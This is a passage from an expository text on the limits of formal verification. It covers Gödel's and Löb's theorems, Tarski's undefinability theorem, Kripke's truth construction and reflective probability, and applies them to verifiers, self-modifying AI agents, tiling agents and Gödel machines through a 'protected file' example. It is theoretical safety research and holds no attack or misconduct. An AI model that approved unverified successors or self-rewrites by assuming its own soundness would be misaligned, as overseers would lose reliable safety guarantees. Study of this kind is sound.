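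The restriction does not apply to a proof that someone has already written down. For any particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n codes such a proof, T proves φ and therefore the conditional. If it does not, T can prove this, and the conditional holds because its first half is false. T lacks the general principle covering proofs that nobody has specified. A verifier based on T can therefore check proofs from another system one at a time, but it cannot prove in advance that whatever the other system proves in T will be true. This is a problem for agents that must trust their successors, and for anyone who wants to verify a proof checker in its own logic.

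### What a self-issued consistency proof would be worth

Even if a theory T could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including its own consistency statement. If T meets P1–P3, it proves Con(T) only if it is inconsistent, so such a proof would be conclusive evidence against T's consistency. T itself proves this implication, in the form □¬□⊥ → □⊥.

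A consistent theory can also prove that it is inconsistent. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the new theory, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the axiom. But the new theory contains all the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so it proves its own inconsistency. It is then a consistent theory that proves a false existence claim, namely that there is a proof of a contradiction from its axioms.

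The second theorem matters more when we use one theory to prove another consistent. Hilbert hoped to justify powerful theories, such as set theory, by proving them consistent in a much weaker theory that nobody doubted. But if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so no weaker theory can prove it either. A stronger theory can, but a proof that assumes even more will hardly reassure someone who doubts set theory.

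The consistency of T may still be knowable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem concerns derivability in T, and that for many theories mathematicians can argue conclusively for consistency by other means. Such an argument uses something that the theory itself does not contain.

### Finite parts of Peano arithmetic

Peano arithmetic, or PA, has infinitely many axioms, and it proves the consistency of every finite set W of them. The proof shows that the axioms in W are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so W never proves 0 = 1, which is false. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences of arithmetic, so PA uses a *partial truth definition*, a formula that defines truth for sentences up to a given complexity. Logicians measure this complexity by how deeply the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" alternate. One partial truth definition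 is enough for each W, because any proof of a contradiction from W can be turned into one whose formulas stay below a fixed complexity.

PA also proves the reflection principle for W: if W proves φ, then φ. The diagonal program searches for a proof in W that it is safe, and deletes the file if it finds one. W cannot prove this program safe unless W is inconsistent, but PA can. By reflection, if W had such a proof, the program would be safe, yet it would find the proof and delete the file. So there is no such proof, and the program never deletes the file.

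PA cannot combine these results into a proof of its own consistency, even though every proof in PA uses only finitely many axioms. PA does prove that, for every n, it can prove the consistency of its first n axioms. To conclude from this that the first n axioms are consistent for every n, PA would need a reflection principle that lets it pass from "provable" to "true" for all n at once, and it has no such principle. The individual results also do little for someone who doubts PA. If W contains enough arithmetic for the second theorem to apply, any proof of W's consistency has to use something that W cannot prove.

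### Ruling out short contradictions

One can also limit the length of proofs instead of the axioms. Let Con(T, n) be the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols. If T is consistent, it can prove Con(T, n) for each n by checking every candidate proof, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with n. Freund and Pakhomov report in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) that the logician Pavel Pudlák showed, for a large class of natural theories, that T can prove Con(T, n) in a proof of length at most polynomial in n. Partial truth definitions again make this possible, because formulas in a proof of n symbols have limited complexity.

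Harvey Friedman and Pudlák proved that these proofs have length at least n^ε for some ε > 0. The argument uses a bounded version of Gödel's sentence, equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has no proof in T of length at most n. For suitable theories with finitely many axioms and a particular proof system, Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives closer bounds, of order n/(log n)² from below and order n from above.

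The lower bound implies the second incompleteness theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. Writing the number n takes only about log n symbols. If T proved that no proof of any length ends in a contradiction, substituting n into that statement would give a proof of Con(T, n) with length of order log n. For large n this is less than n^ε, which contradicts the lower bound.

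*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers whom such proofs could persuade. Suppose someone distrusts PA but accepts a weaker system S. If S had a reasonably short proof that PA has no contradiction within n symbols, for n near the limit of what anyone could write down, she would have good reason to stop looking for contradictions. But Pudlák and others conjecture that in such weaker systems the length of these proofs grows faster than any polynomial in n. In that case, any proof she could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof. Pudlák similarly conjectures that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs that its extension T + Con(T) is free of contradictions up to length n. If these conjectures are right, a theory can have polynomial-length proofs that rule out contradictions up to length n in itself, but not in a substantially stronger theory.

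### Willard's self-verifying theories

The logician Dan Willard instead weakened the arithmetic. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, Willard (2011) studies theories that contain an axiom declaring their own consistency. Such an axiom refers to the whole theory, including itself, and the diagonal lemma makes it possible to write one. But adding it makes most theories inconsistent. If we add it to PA, for example, the new theory proves its own consistency, so by the second theorem it is inconsistent. The difficulty is to find theories that remain consistent.

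Willard's theories prove their own consistency by giving up the axiom that multiplication is *total*, meaning that any two numbers have a product. They can still express the relation "z is the product of x and y", but they do not prove that such a z always exists. This limits how quickly they can prove that larger numbers exist. Starting from 2, ten doublings give 2,048, while ten squarings give 2^1024, a number with more than 300 digits. Proofs about proofs involve very large code numbers, and without total multiplication these theories cannot prove that all the numbers needed for Gödel's argument exist.

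How much a theory must give up to prove its own consistency depends on the kind of proof considered. Some theories with total addition but without total multiplication can consistently assert that no contradiction has a proof by *semantic tableaux*, a method that breaks a sentence down into its parts and does not use intermediate lemmas. Natural theories with total multiplication cannot prove their consistency even for tableaux. Willard credits Pudlák, Robert Solovay and others with showing that natural theories cannot prove their consistency for ordinary proofs, in which one can derive a lemma and then use it, even if the only operation they treat as total is adding one. Some theories that do not treat adding one as total can prove their consistency for ordinary proofs.

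These theories would be awkward to use as verifiers. A theory that does not prove multiplication total cannot prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always finishes. The self-consistency axiom is also not evidence that the theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory could contain it too. Willard has to prove consistency from outside the theory. His motive is partly philosophical. He finds it hard to imagine how people could motivate themselves to think at all without at least tentatively assuming that their thinking is consistent.

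### Artemov's reading of consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to express consistency. He made the argument in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) and developed it in several later papers.

Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". Con(PA) is the single sentence "for all x, C(x)". Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, proposes to read consistency as the infinite series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. He attributes this view to Hilbert, who wanted an operation that would take any given derivation and show it to be free of contradictions. To prove a series, Artemov requires a *selector proof*, which has two parts:

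- a selector s, an algorithm that computes for each n a proof of C(n) in PA;
- a proof in PA that s succeeds for every n.

Given a derivation, Artemov's selector finds a bound on the complexity of its formulas and uses the partial truth definition for that bound. It then constructs a proof in PA that every line of the derivation is true under this definition, while 0 = 1 is not. So the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. PA can prove that this procedure always works.

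The result does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because PA has proved "for every x, C(x) has a proof" and not "for every x, C(x)". Deriving the second statement from the first would again require a reflection principle that PA does not have. If the proofs of all the C(n) used a single finite set of axioms, PA would have reflection for that set and could prove Con(PA). The proofs must therefore use more and more axioms as the derivations become more complex.

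Artemov gives two main reasons for preferring the series. The first is that the axioms of PA have unintended interpretations, which contain infinitely large "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these interpretations Con(PA) is false, because one of the extra numbers satisfies the formula for coding a proof of 0 = 1, even though it does not code any actual finite proof. Con(PA) is therefore a stronger claim than Hilbert needed, and Artemov calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from its unprovability that consistency is unprovable. His second reason is that mathematicians accept selector proofs elsewhere. For example, the textbook proof of complete induction shows how to derive the principle for any given formula, and no single sentence of PA covers all formulas.

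A selector proof probably does not show what we want to know, though. Someone who accepts it learns that PA proves C(n) for every n. To conclude that every C(n) is true, they must assume that C(n) is true whenever PA proves it, which amounts to assuming that PA is consistent. There is even a trivial selector, which checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If n does not, the record of the check gives a proof of C(n). If it does, PA is inconsistent, and C(n) follows from the contradiction. PA can prove that this selector always works, but the proof is valid whether or not PA is consistent.

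In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) discusses this selector and excludes it because it does not come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency. He requires such an argument first, and uses the formal version only to check that the argument assumes nothing beyond PA. Deciding what counts as genuine takes informal judgement, but he replies that the usual view needs this too, for example to reject Rosser's formula as an expression of consistency. This is a fair reply, but it means that belief in consistency is justified by the informal argument, which relies on the axioms of PA, and not by the formal selector proof. The method based on partial truth definitions also works for the theory that adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA. By Artemov's standard, that theory would prove its own consistency series, although it also proves that a contradiction exists.

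Suppose a program searches the proofs of PA and deletes the protected file if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. PA cannot prove this program safe, because its safety is equivalent to Con(PA). But Artemov's selector provides, for each n, a proof that the program does not delete the file when it checks the number n. A verifier that accepted selector proofs as certificates would therefore approve the program. The approval would be correct if PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that this verifier is sound.

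Artemov claims that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. His claim is reasonable for checking derivations that a system has already produced, since for each one, PA can show that it does not end in a contradiction. But Löb's theorem still applies, so a system that reasons in PA cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

Selector proofs also have a limit. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed in 2019 that PA has no selector proof of consistency for PA + Con(PA) or any stronger theory. If PA is consistent, every sentence it proves of the form "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is true. A selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA) could therefore be turned into an ordinary proof within that theory of its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem forbids. Gadsby shows in *Properties of Selector Proofs*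 (2025) that infinitely many true extensions of PA fall below this limit, and suggests using selector proofs to compare theories. For programs like those in the protected-file example, any safety claim with a selector proof in PA has an ordinary proof in PA + Con(PA). A verifier that accepts selector proofs in PA can therefore establish no more such claims than one that adds the consistency of PA as an axiom.

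## Why no verifier can define truth for its own language

The verifiers so far have been programs or searches for proofs. One might hope to do better with a judge that is neither, such as a panel of experts or a machine that can do what no algorithm can. Alfred Tarski's *undefinability theorem* limits these judges too, because it depends on what a language can express and not on what anyone can compute. It states that no formula True(x) in the language of arithmetic satisfies

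$$\varphi \leftrightarrow \mathrm{True}(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner)$$

for every sentence φ of that language, when we read the sentences as claims about the natural numbers.

Suppose such a formula existed. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence λ for which

$$\lambda \leftrightarrow \neg\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner \lambda \urcorner)$$

The sentence λ, which is equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), formalizes the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". By assumption, λ is also equivalent to True(⌜λ⌝), so True(⌜λ⌝) would be equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible.

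The proof uses only negation and the diagonal lemma, so it also applies to richer languages, such as the language of set theory. Gödel found the result in 1930 and described it in a letter to John von Neumann the next year, but never published it. Tarski added it to his monograph on truth after the manuscript had gone to the printer in 1931, and the monograph appeared in 1933.

### Judges that are not algorithms

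Tarski's theorem gives a short proof that a sound theory T leaves some truth unproved. Arithmetic can express "x is provable in T" but not "x is true", so the provable sentences and the true sentences can't be the same. This proof assumes that T is sound, whereas Gödel's assumes only that T is consistent. But it doesn't require that a computer can recognise the axioms.

For example, adding every true sentence of the form "p never deletes the file" to Peano arithmetic as an axiom gives a sound theory that proves every true safety claim about the protected file, although no algorithm can recognise its axioms. The language of arithmetic can express which programs are safe, so it can also define which sentences the theory proves. By Tarski's theorem, it cannot define which of its own sentences are true, so there is some other true sentence of arithmetic that the theory cannot prove. A judge with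 superhuman powers could therefore be right about the file in every case and still not be right about everything its language can express.

The theorem applies only if the language can define the judge's verdicts. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is a perfect judge of arithmetic, and the theorem does not apply to it because arithmetic cannot define it. In principle, a committee could also be right about all of arithmetic if no arithmetical formula describes its verdicts. But if we add a predicate "the committee accepts x" to the language, Luo and Xu's anti-acceptance argument applies, and the committee cannot be right about every sentence of the larger language. The committee needs that larger language to assess a system that reacts to the committee's verdicts.

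Banning sentences that refer to themselves would not remove the problem. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) imagines that Jones says "most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false", and Nixon says "everything Jones says about Watergate is true". If Jones says nothing else about Watergate, and Nixon's other assertions about it are half true and half false, each statement is true if and only if it is false, though nothing in the wording of either one reveals this.

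### Tarski's ladder of languages

Tarski's theorem allows us to define truth for a language in a stronger language. Call the language of arithmetic L₀. The language L₁ adds a predicate for truth in L₀, L₂ adds one for truth in L₁, and so on. In L₁ we can write a sentence equivalent to "this is not a true sentence of L₀". It causes no contradiction, because it belongs to L₁ and not to L₀, and so it is true.

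Mathematics has a hierarchy of languages, each of which can define truth for the one below it. Second-order arithmetic, which covers sets of numbers as well as numbers, defines truth for ordinary arithmetic, and set theory defines truth for second-order arithmetic. Similarly, a verifier needs an outside judge with a stronger language, whose claims need another judge with a still stronger language, and so on without end.

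The ladder also rules out some harmless statements. In another of Kripke's examples, Nixon's former lawyer John Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same of Dean. If Dean has made one other statement about Watergate that is true, Nixon's claim is false. If Nixon's other statements are all false too, Dean's claim is true. But a statement on the ladder can only concern statements at lower levels, so Dean's claim and Nixon's cannot each cover the other. Two verifiers that each assess everything the other reports would face the same restriction, even when the facts settle which reports are true.

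A speaker also has to choose a level in advance, often without knowing the levels of the statements under discussion. Kripke thinks a statement's level should instead depend on the facts.

### Truth for sentences of limited complexity

A language can define truth for part of itself, as Peano arithmetic does with its partial truth definitions. The simplest case is the *Σ₁ sentences*, which have the form "there is a number x such that B(x)", where a finite calculation settles B(x) for any given x. Examples are "p deletes the file at some point" and the denial of Goldbach's conjecture.

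Let True₁(s) be the formula "s codes a Σ₁ sentence ∃x B(x), and some number codes a value of x together with a successful check of B(x)". This one formula defines truth for Σ₁ sentences of any length. It has the form "there is a number such that ...", so, as Kripke notes, truth for Σ₁ sentences is itself Σ₁.

The diagonal lemma still gives a sentence λ₁ that is equivalent to ¬True₁(⌜λ₁⌝). But λ₁ is the negation of an existence claim, so it does not have the Σ₁ form. True₁ holds only of Σ₁ sentences, so it does not hold of λ₁, and λ₁ is therefore true. This is not a contradiction, because True₁ has to match truth only for Σ₁ sentences.

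The denial of a Σ₁ sentence is true when True₁ does not hold of that sentence. "p never deletes the file" is such a denial, so arithmetic can define truth for all claims of this kind, although no algorithm can decide them all. "p stops whatever number n it reads" needs a more complex formula because it means that *for every* n *there is* a run that stops. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" requires another formula, and by Tarski's theorem no single formula covers all the levels. A verifier can therefore have a definition of truth for all the claims it judges if their complexity has a fixed limit, but it has to leave out some claims about its own verdicts.

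### Kripke's construction

The ladder and the partial definitions keep every sentence either true or false. In that setting, as *The Central Theorems of Kripke’s Theory of Truth* explains, interpreting the word "true" means choosing a set E of sentences to which it applies. Because of the liar, E can never be exactly the set of sentences that this choice makes true. Kripke keeps a single word "true" and allows some sentences to have no truth value. He builds up its meaning in stages:

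1. At stage 0, "true" has no meaning yet. Sentences that do not use the word have their usual values. A sentence "A or B" is true if at least one part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise has no value.
2. At each later stage, "A is true" is true if A was true at the stage before, and false if A was false.
3. After all the finite stages, pool the results and continue in the same way.

A sentence that has received a value keeps it, because later stages only fill gaps. The process must eventually stop producing new values, since otherwise it would run out of sentences. At that point, A and "A is true" are either both true, both false or both without a value, so the language contains its own truth predicate. Kripke calls this stage a fixed point and the sentences that have received a value *grounded*.

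| Sentence | Stage at which it gets a value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | 0 | true |
| 0 = 0 or λ | 0 | true |
| "0 = 1" is true | 1 | false |
| "'0 = 0' is true" is true | 2 | true |
| This sentence is true | never | could consistently be either |
| λ, the liar | never | none is possible |

The sentence "this sentence is true" gets no value, but one could start the process by declaring it true or false and still reach a fixed point. The liar sentence has no value in any fixed point. Dean's and Nixon's claims get the expected values, at stages that depend on what else the two have said.

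The liar sentence λ is not true, but we can no longer say so in the language, because the sentence "λ is not true" has no truth value either. *Pointer to truth* (Gaifman, 1992) calls this problem the strong liar, where we seem unable to state the correct conclusion without repeating the sentence whose truth we deny, or an equivalent one. To state it, we have to move to a stronger language, which takes us back to the hierarchy of languages.

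Kripke's rules also leave some theorems of classical logic without a truth value. These include "λ or not λ", and "if λ then λ" when we read it as "not λ or λ". Kripke describes an alternative, *supervaluation*, which makes all the theorems of classical logic true, but then "A or B" can be true when neither A nor B is. Logicians are still working on the conditional. *Adequate conditionals and Kripke’s theory of truth* (Stern, 2024) introduces one that keeps the usual rule for proving "if A then B" by deriving B from A.

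Truth-value gaps don't solve the problem for safety claims about programs. These claims are sentences of arithmetic, so each is true or false at stage 0, whether or not a verifier can decide it.

### Probabilities in place of verdicts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 post *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* criticizes Kripke-style gaps for leaving many properties of interest undefined, not only contrived paradoxes. The post excerpts a paper by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász that appeared as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. The paper replaces "true" and "false" with probabilities and examines how accurately a language can describe the probabilities of its own sentences.

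Let P assign a number between 0 and 1 to each sentence. P is *coherent* if there is a probability distribution μ over interpretations of the language such that P(φ) is the total weight of the interpretations M in which φ is true:

$$P(\varphi) = \mu(\{M : M \models \varphi\})$$

It follows that contradictions get 0, tautologies get 1, and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). If we add a symbol P to the language to stand for this assignment, the symbol cannot describe the assignment exactly. *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* shows this with a sentence G equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) were 1, an exact description would make it certain that P(⌜G⌝) = 1, so G would be certainly false and P(G) would be 0, a contradiction. If P(G) were less than 1, it would be certain that P(⌜G⌝) < 1, so G would be certainly true and P(G) would be 1, also a contradiction.

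The 2013 paper proves that a slightly weaker principle can hold. For all sentences φ and rational numbers a and b:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, then the sentence stating this has probability 1. The interval must be open, so it can be arbitrarily narrow but cannot be a single point.

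For example, suppose a program can use a device that reports the values of P. Let S be the sentence "this program never deletes the protected file". The program looks up P(⌜S⌝) and deletes the file if and only if the value is at least 0.9. Then S is equivalent to P(⌜S⌝) < 0.9.

- Suppose P(S) = 0.95. This lies between 0.9 and 1, so "P(⌜S⌝) is above 0.9" has probability 1. S is then certainly false, so P(S) = 0, a contradiction.
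- Suppose P(S) = 0.8. Then "P(⌜S⌝) is below 0.9" has probability 1. S is certainly true, so P(S) = 1, again a contradiction.

The same reasoning excludes every value except 0.9. If the value is 0.9, the principle makes it certain that P(⌜S⌝) lies between 0.8999 and 0.9001, but leaves open whether P(⌜S⌝) is below 0.9. Since S is equivalent to P(⌜S⌝) < 0.9, this inequality has probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that P(⌜S⌝) is 0.9 or slightly more.

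The device therefore reports 0.9, and the program deletes the file. P describes itself almost perfectly but still assigns a probability of 90% to a false safety claim, because the program's behaviour depends on the one detail that the principle does not settle. The result avoids the obstacle that Tarski's theorem poses to self-description, but a user who acts on a threshold can still be wrong about a program built around that threshold.

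P(⌜S⌝) is certain to lie in every open interval around 0.9, but it probably lies below 0.9. This is possible only in interpretations that contain infinitely small differences between numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any P that is coherent and satisfies the principle gives all its weight to non-standard interpretations, and none to the ordinary natural numbers. This does not by itself make P wrong about ordinary arithmetic, since some non-standard interpretations agree with the standard one on every sentence of arithmetic.

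### Why no algorithm computes such probabilities

The proof that P exists pairs each coherent assignment P with the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every correct statement of the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b about P's values. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some P belongs to its own set. That P satisfies the principle, but the theorem gives no procedure for calculating its values.

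No algorithm can even approximate a coherent P that gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic, so a cleverer proof would not help. If an algorithm could, it could also go through all sentences in order and keep either each sentence or its negation, choosing one whose probability, given everything kept so far, is more than 1/3. At least one of the two always qualifies, and a good enough approximation is enough to find one. The kept sentences would form a consistent and complete theory that includes arithmetic, and an algorithm could decide which sentences belong to it. Rosser's version of the first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory.

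An algorithm can, however, produce guesses that eventually settle on the right values without ever indicating how close they are. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs a P of this kind that satisfies the principle. The logical induction algorithm, described in the next section, also revises its probabilities forever.

Self-certification remains a problem even for an ideal P. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that P must give probability zero to the combined claim that P is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle stated inside the language. *How to express self-referential probability* offers an alternative that combines probabilities with truth-value gaps by applying Kripke's construction to statements about probability.

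### Estimators that can change their minds

Some claims may be true and unprovable because they have no useful structure. Suppose f is a function that outputs 0 or 1 without any pattern, and a program computes f(1), f(2) and so on. After the first hundred values, the program deletes the protected file if the share of ones ever falls to 1% or less. If the values behave like independent coin flips, the probability that it ever deletes the file is less than one in 10²⁸. But a proof that it never does would have to use some special feature of f, and f may have none. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, use a similar function to argue that unprovability is probably common, and that Gödel's sentences are only its best-known examples.

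They want a *heuristic estimator*: an efficient program Ẽ that takes a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the claim's probability. Unlike with proofs, a later argument can undermine an earlier one. For example, if we treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we expect infinitely many such pairs, but we revise that estimate once we notice that one of the two numbers is always even. They list six properties that a good estimator should have and know of no estimator that has them all.

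Say that Ẽ becomes *lastingly certain* of a claim if arguments can bring its estimate as close to 1 as we like, and no further arguments can then bring it down again. No estimator that treats a claim and its negation consistently can become lastingly certain of every true sentence. Since Ẽ is a program, arithmetic can describe its estimates, and the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with

$$G \leftrightarrow \tilde{E} \text{ never becomes lastingly certain of } G$$

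Suppose G is false. Then Ẽ can become lastingly certain of G. If Ẽ could also become lastingly certain of every truth, including ¬G, then giving it both sets of arguments at once would keep its estimates for G and ¬G above 0.9, which is impossible because the two must add up to 1. So G is true, and Ẽ never becomes lastingly certain of it.

Christiano and colleagues state their diagonal argument for a weaker requirement, that further arguments can always bring the estimate for a true sentence back towards 1, whatever arguments came before. The diagonal argument works only if the estimates converge. An estimator that always adopts the conclusion of the longest argument meets this requirement for every sentence, true or false, because a longer argument is always possible.

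They call an estimator sound if every true sentence remains plausible, meaning that further arguments can always bring its estimate back above some fixed positive number. Equivalently, Ẽ never becomes lastingly certain of anything false. They know of no diagonal argument against soundness. Consider a sentence H that is equivalent to "Ẽ becomes lastingly certain that H is false". If Ẽ became lastingly certain that H is false, H would be true and Ẽ would be unsound. But a sound Ẽ could avoid this if its estimate for H kept rising and falling forever as new arguments arrived. They suggest that the estimate for a sentence like G might settle slightly below 1, with the gap reflecting the estimator's remaining doubt about its own soundness.

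Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and so is an estimator that gives a claim probability 0 only when it has a disproof, provided its proof system is sound. Finding a sound estimator that also draws useful conclusions is hard. No known obstacle rules out such an estimator, but this doesn't show that it exists.

The paper also speculates that an estimator might be able to trust itself in a way that Löb's theorem rules out for a formal theory. Set theory, like Peano arithmetic, can prove that each finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof. An estimator could treat the existence of an argument as a reason to believe its conclusion, and so become almost certain that the whole theory is consistent, while still revising its estimate if a contradiction turned up. Löb's theorem does not obviously apply to such a revisable inference, but the idea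 cannot be tested until someone builds a suitable estimator.

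## Systems that must approve their own successors

An agent that can rewrite its own code has to decide whether the new version is safe to run. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent must reason about itself as just another physical system, with parts that can change and work against each other. Suppose the agent accepts only what it can prove, and wants to replace itself with a copy that decides in the same way but runs faster. Even this change, which ought to be the easiest to approve, requires a proof that the copy will decide well. Since the copy decides by the same kind of proof as the original, the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy, which Löb's theorem rules out.

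Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further agents in turn. They named these *tiling agents* because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Let A be an agent that guards the protected file. It reasons in a formal theory T that includes arithmetic and a description of A's computer. Let Safe(a) be the sentence "performing action a does not lead to the deletion of the file". A performs a only if it finds a proof of Safe(a) in T, and otherwise does nothing. If T is sound, no action A performs leads to the deletion of the file.

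Fallenstein and Soares (2014) give a version for goals of any kind in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever component that nobody has to trust. The suggester can propose another action together with a proof that its expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes, is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid.

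Now A considers building an agent B and handing control to it. B works exactly as A does and uses the same theory T. A tries to prove that this is safe:

1. B performs an action b only if it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T. A can establish this by reading B's code.
2. Therefore, if B performs b, then □Safe(b).
3. If □Safe(b), then Safe(b).
4. Therefore everything B does is safe, and so is building B.

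This argument convinced us that A is safe, but we assumed that T is sound, and A would have to prove that. Step 3 is the reflection principle for Safe(b), and by Löb's theorem T proves it only for actions that T already proves safe. A needs step 3 for every action open to B, including deleting the file.

Adding step 3 to the theory as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. The diagonal lemma lets us write a theory T* that contains □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □ means provability in T* itself. Löb's theorem then applies to every φ, so T* proves every sentence, including "deleting the file is safe". An agent that reasons in T* approves B, but also approves everything else. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the theory would even prove that the successor's fallback is the worst possible policy, because it would prove every alternative at least as good.

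An agent that keeps the original T is sound but not complete, since it does not accept B even though B is safe. B is an ordinary successor, whereas the diagonal program was designed to defeat its verifier.

A could keep control and have B submit each proof for checking, since T can verify any particular proof. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver describes a machine M whose assistant reports a proof of the sentence M needs in order to act. M knows the assistant reasons correctly in M's own theory, but it still has to check the proof line by line. If B is much faster than A, checking every proof gives up most of the benefit of building B.

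A also cannot work out in advance what B will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent must reason abstractly about a smarter successor, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart. They call this the *Vingean principle*. A's approval therefore has to rest on a general fact about how B decides, as in step 1, and A needs step 3 to infer from that fact that B is safe.

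### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computer that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. A participant in the online discussion *AI reflection problem* explains that the machine follows an initial program, which need not be very good, while searching for a proof that replacing its whole code would yield more utility than keeping it. When it finds such a proof, it replaces the code.

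If the machine keeps its old code, it continues to search and might find an even better rewrite later. It must therefore prove that a rewrite is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls the machine's rewrites globally optimal. But this guarantee is relative to the machine's axioms, which describe its hardware, environment and goal. If the axioms wrongly imply that no other user can write to the disk, the machine may prove that a rewrite protects the file when the rewrite actually exposes it. The guarantee also assumes that the theory is sound, which the machine cannot prove.

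The Löbian obstacle limits which rewrites a Gödel machine can make. According to Fallenstein and Soares, their own agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback is to keep choosing actions by the same method, and it is then very difficult for its suggester ever to prove that a change is worthwhile. If the new code contains a slightly better proof searcher, for example, the machine can show that the new code does at least as well as the old only by showing that whatever the new searcher proves useful really is useful, which is step 3 again. The machine can still approve code whose effects it can work out directly, such as a fixed program that does a known calculation faster.

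### Three generations with weaker and weaker theories

An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus its reflection principle, "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", for every φ. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the reflection principle for T₁. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the added axioms are true, so T₁ and T₂ are also sound.

Before agent A₂ builds A₁, which reasons in T₁, it must prove in its own theory T₂ that whatever T₁ proves safe is safe. This is an axiom of T₂, so A₂ approves A₁, and A₁ approves A₀ in the same way. A₀ reasons in Peano arithmetic and cannot approve another agent that does the same. It could at best approve one that uses a finite part of Peano arithmetic, because Peano arithmetic proves reflection for each of its finite parts.

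To see what the system loses at each handover, let cₙ be a program that searches the proofs of Tₙ for a contradiction and deletes the protected file if it finds one. All these programs are safe.

| Agent | Theory | Which of c₀, c₁ and c₂ it can prove safe | Strongest successor in the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₂ | T₂ | c₀ and c₁ | A₁ |
| A₁ | T₁ | c₀ | A₀ |
| A₀ | T₀ | none | none |

The first handover removes the ability to approve c₁, and the second removes the ability to approve c₀. Even if A₁ is a thousand times faster than A₂, it will never approve c₁, which A₂ could approve at once. Each system can also have one fewer generation of successors than its predecessor could. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that starts with T₇, built up from set theory instead of arithmetic, and can rewrite itself only seven times.

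We can continue the series past all the finite stages by numbering the theories with infinite ordinals. An agent that starts at an infinite ordinal need not decide in advance how many descendants it will have, but its line of descendants still ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

### The procrastination paradox

A logic that lets agents trust their successors more can go wrong, as an example from Fallenstein and Soares shows. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons, "If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have found a proof that it gets pressed even if I wait again. Either way it gets pressed, so I can wait." The agent reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

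They call this the *procrastination paradox*. The faulty step goes from "I will have a proof that the button gets pressed" to "the button gets pressed", which is an instance of reflection. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot take this step, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. The obstacle that keeps A from building B therefore also prevents this mistake, and a repair has to remove the obstacle without allowing the mistake.

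The protected file is an easier case than the button because any failure with the file happens at a definite step, and a particular agent is responsible for it. With the button, no single step is where the agents fail. Several of the repairs use this difference.

### Repairs that keep proof

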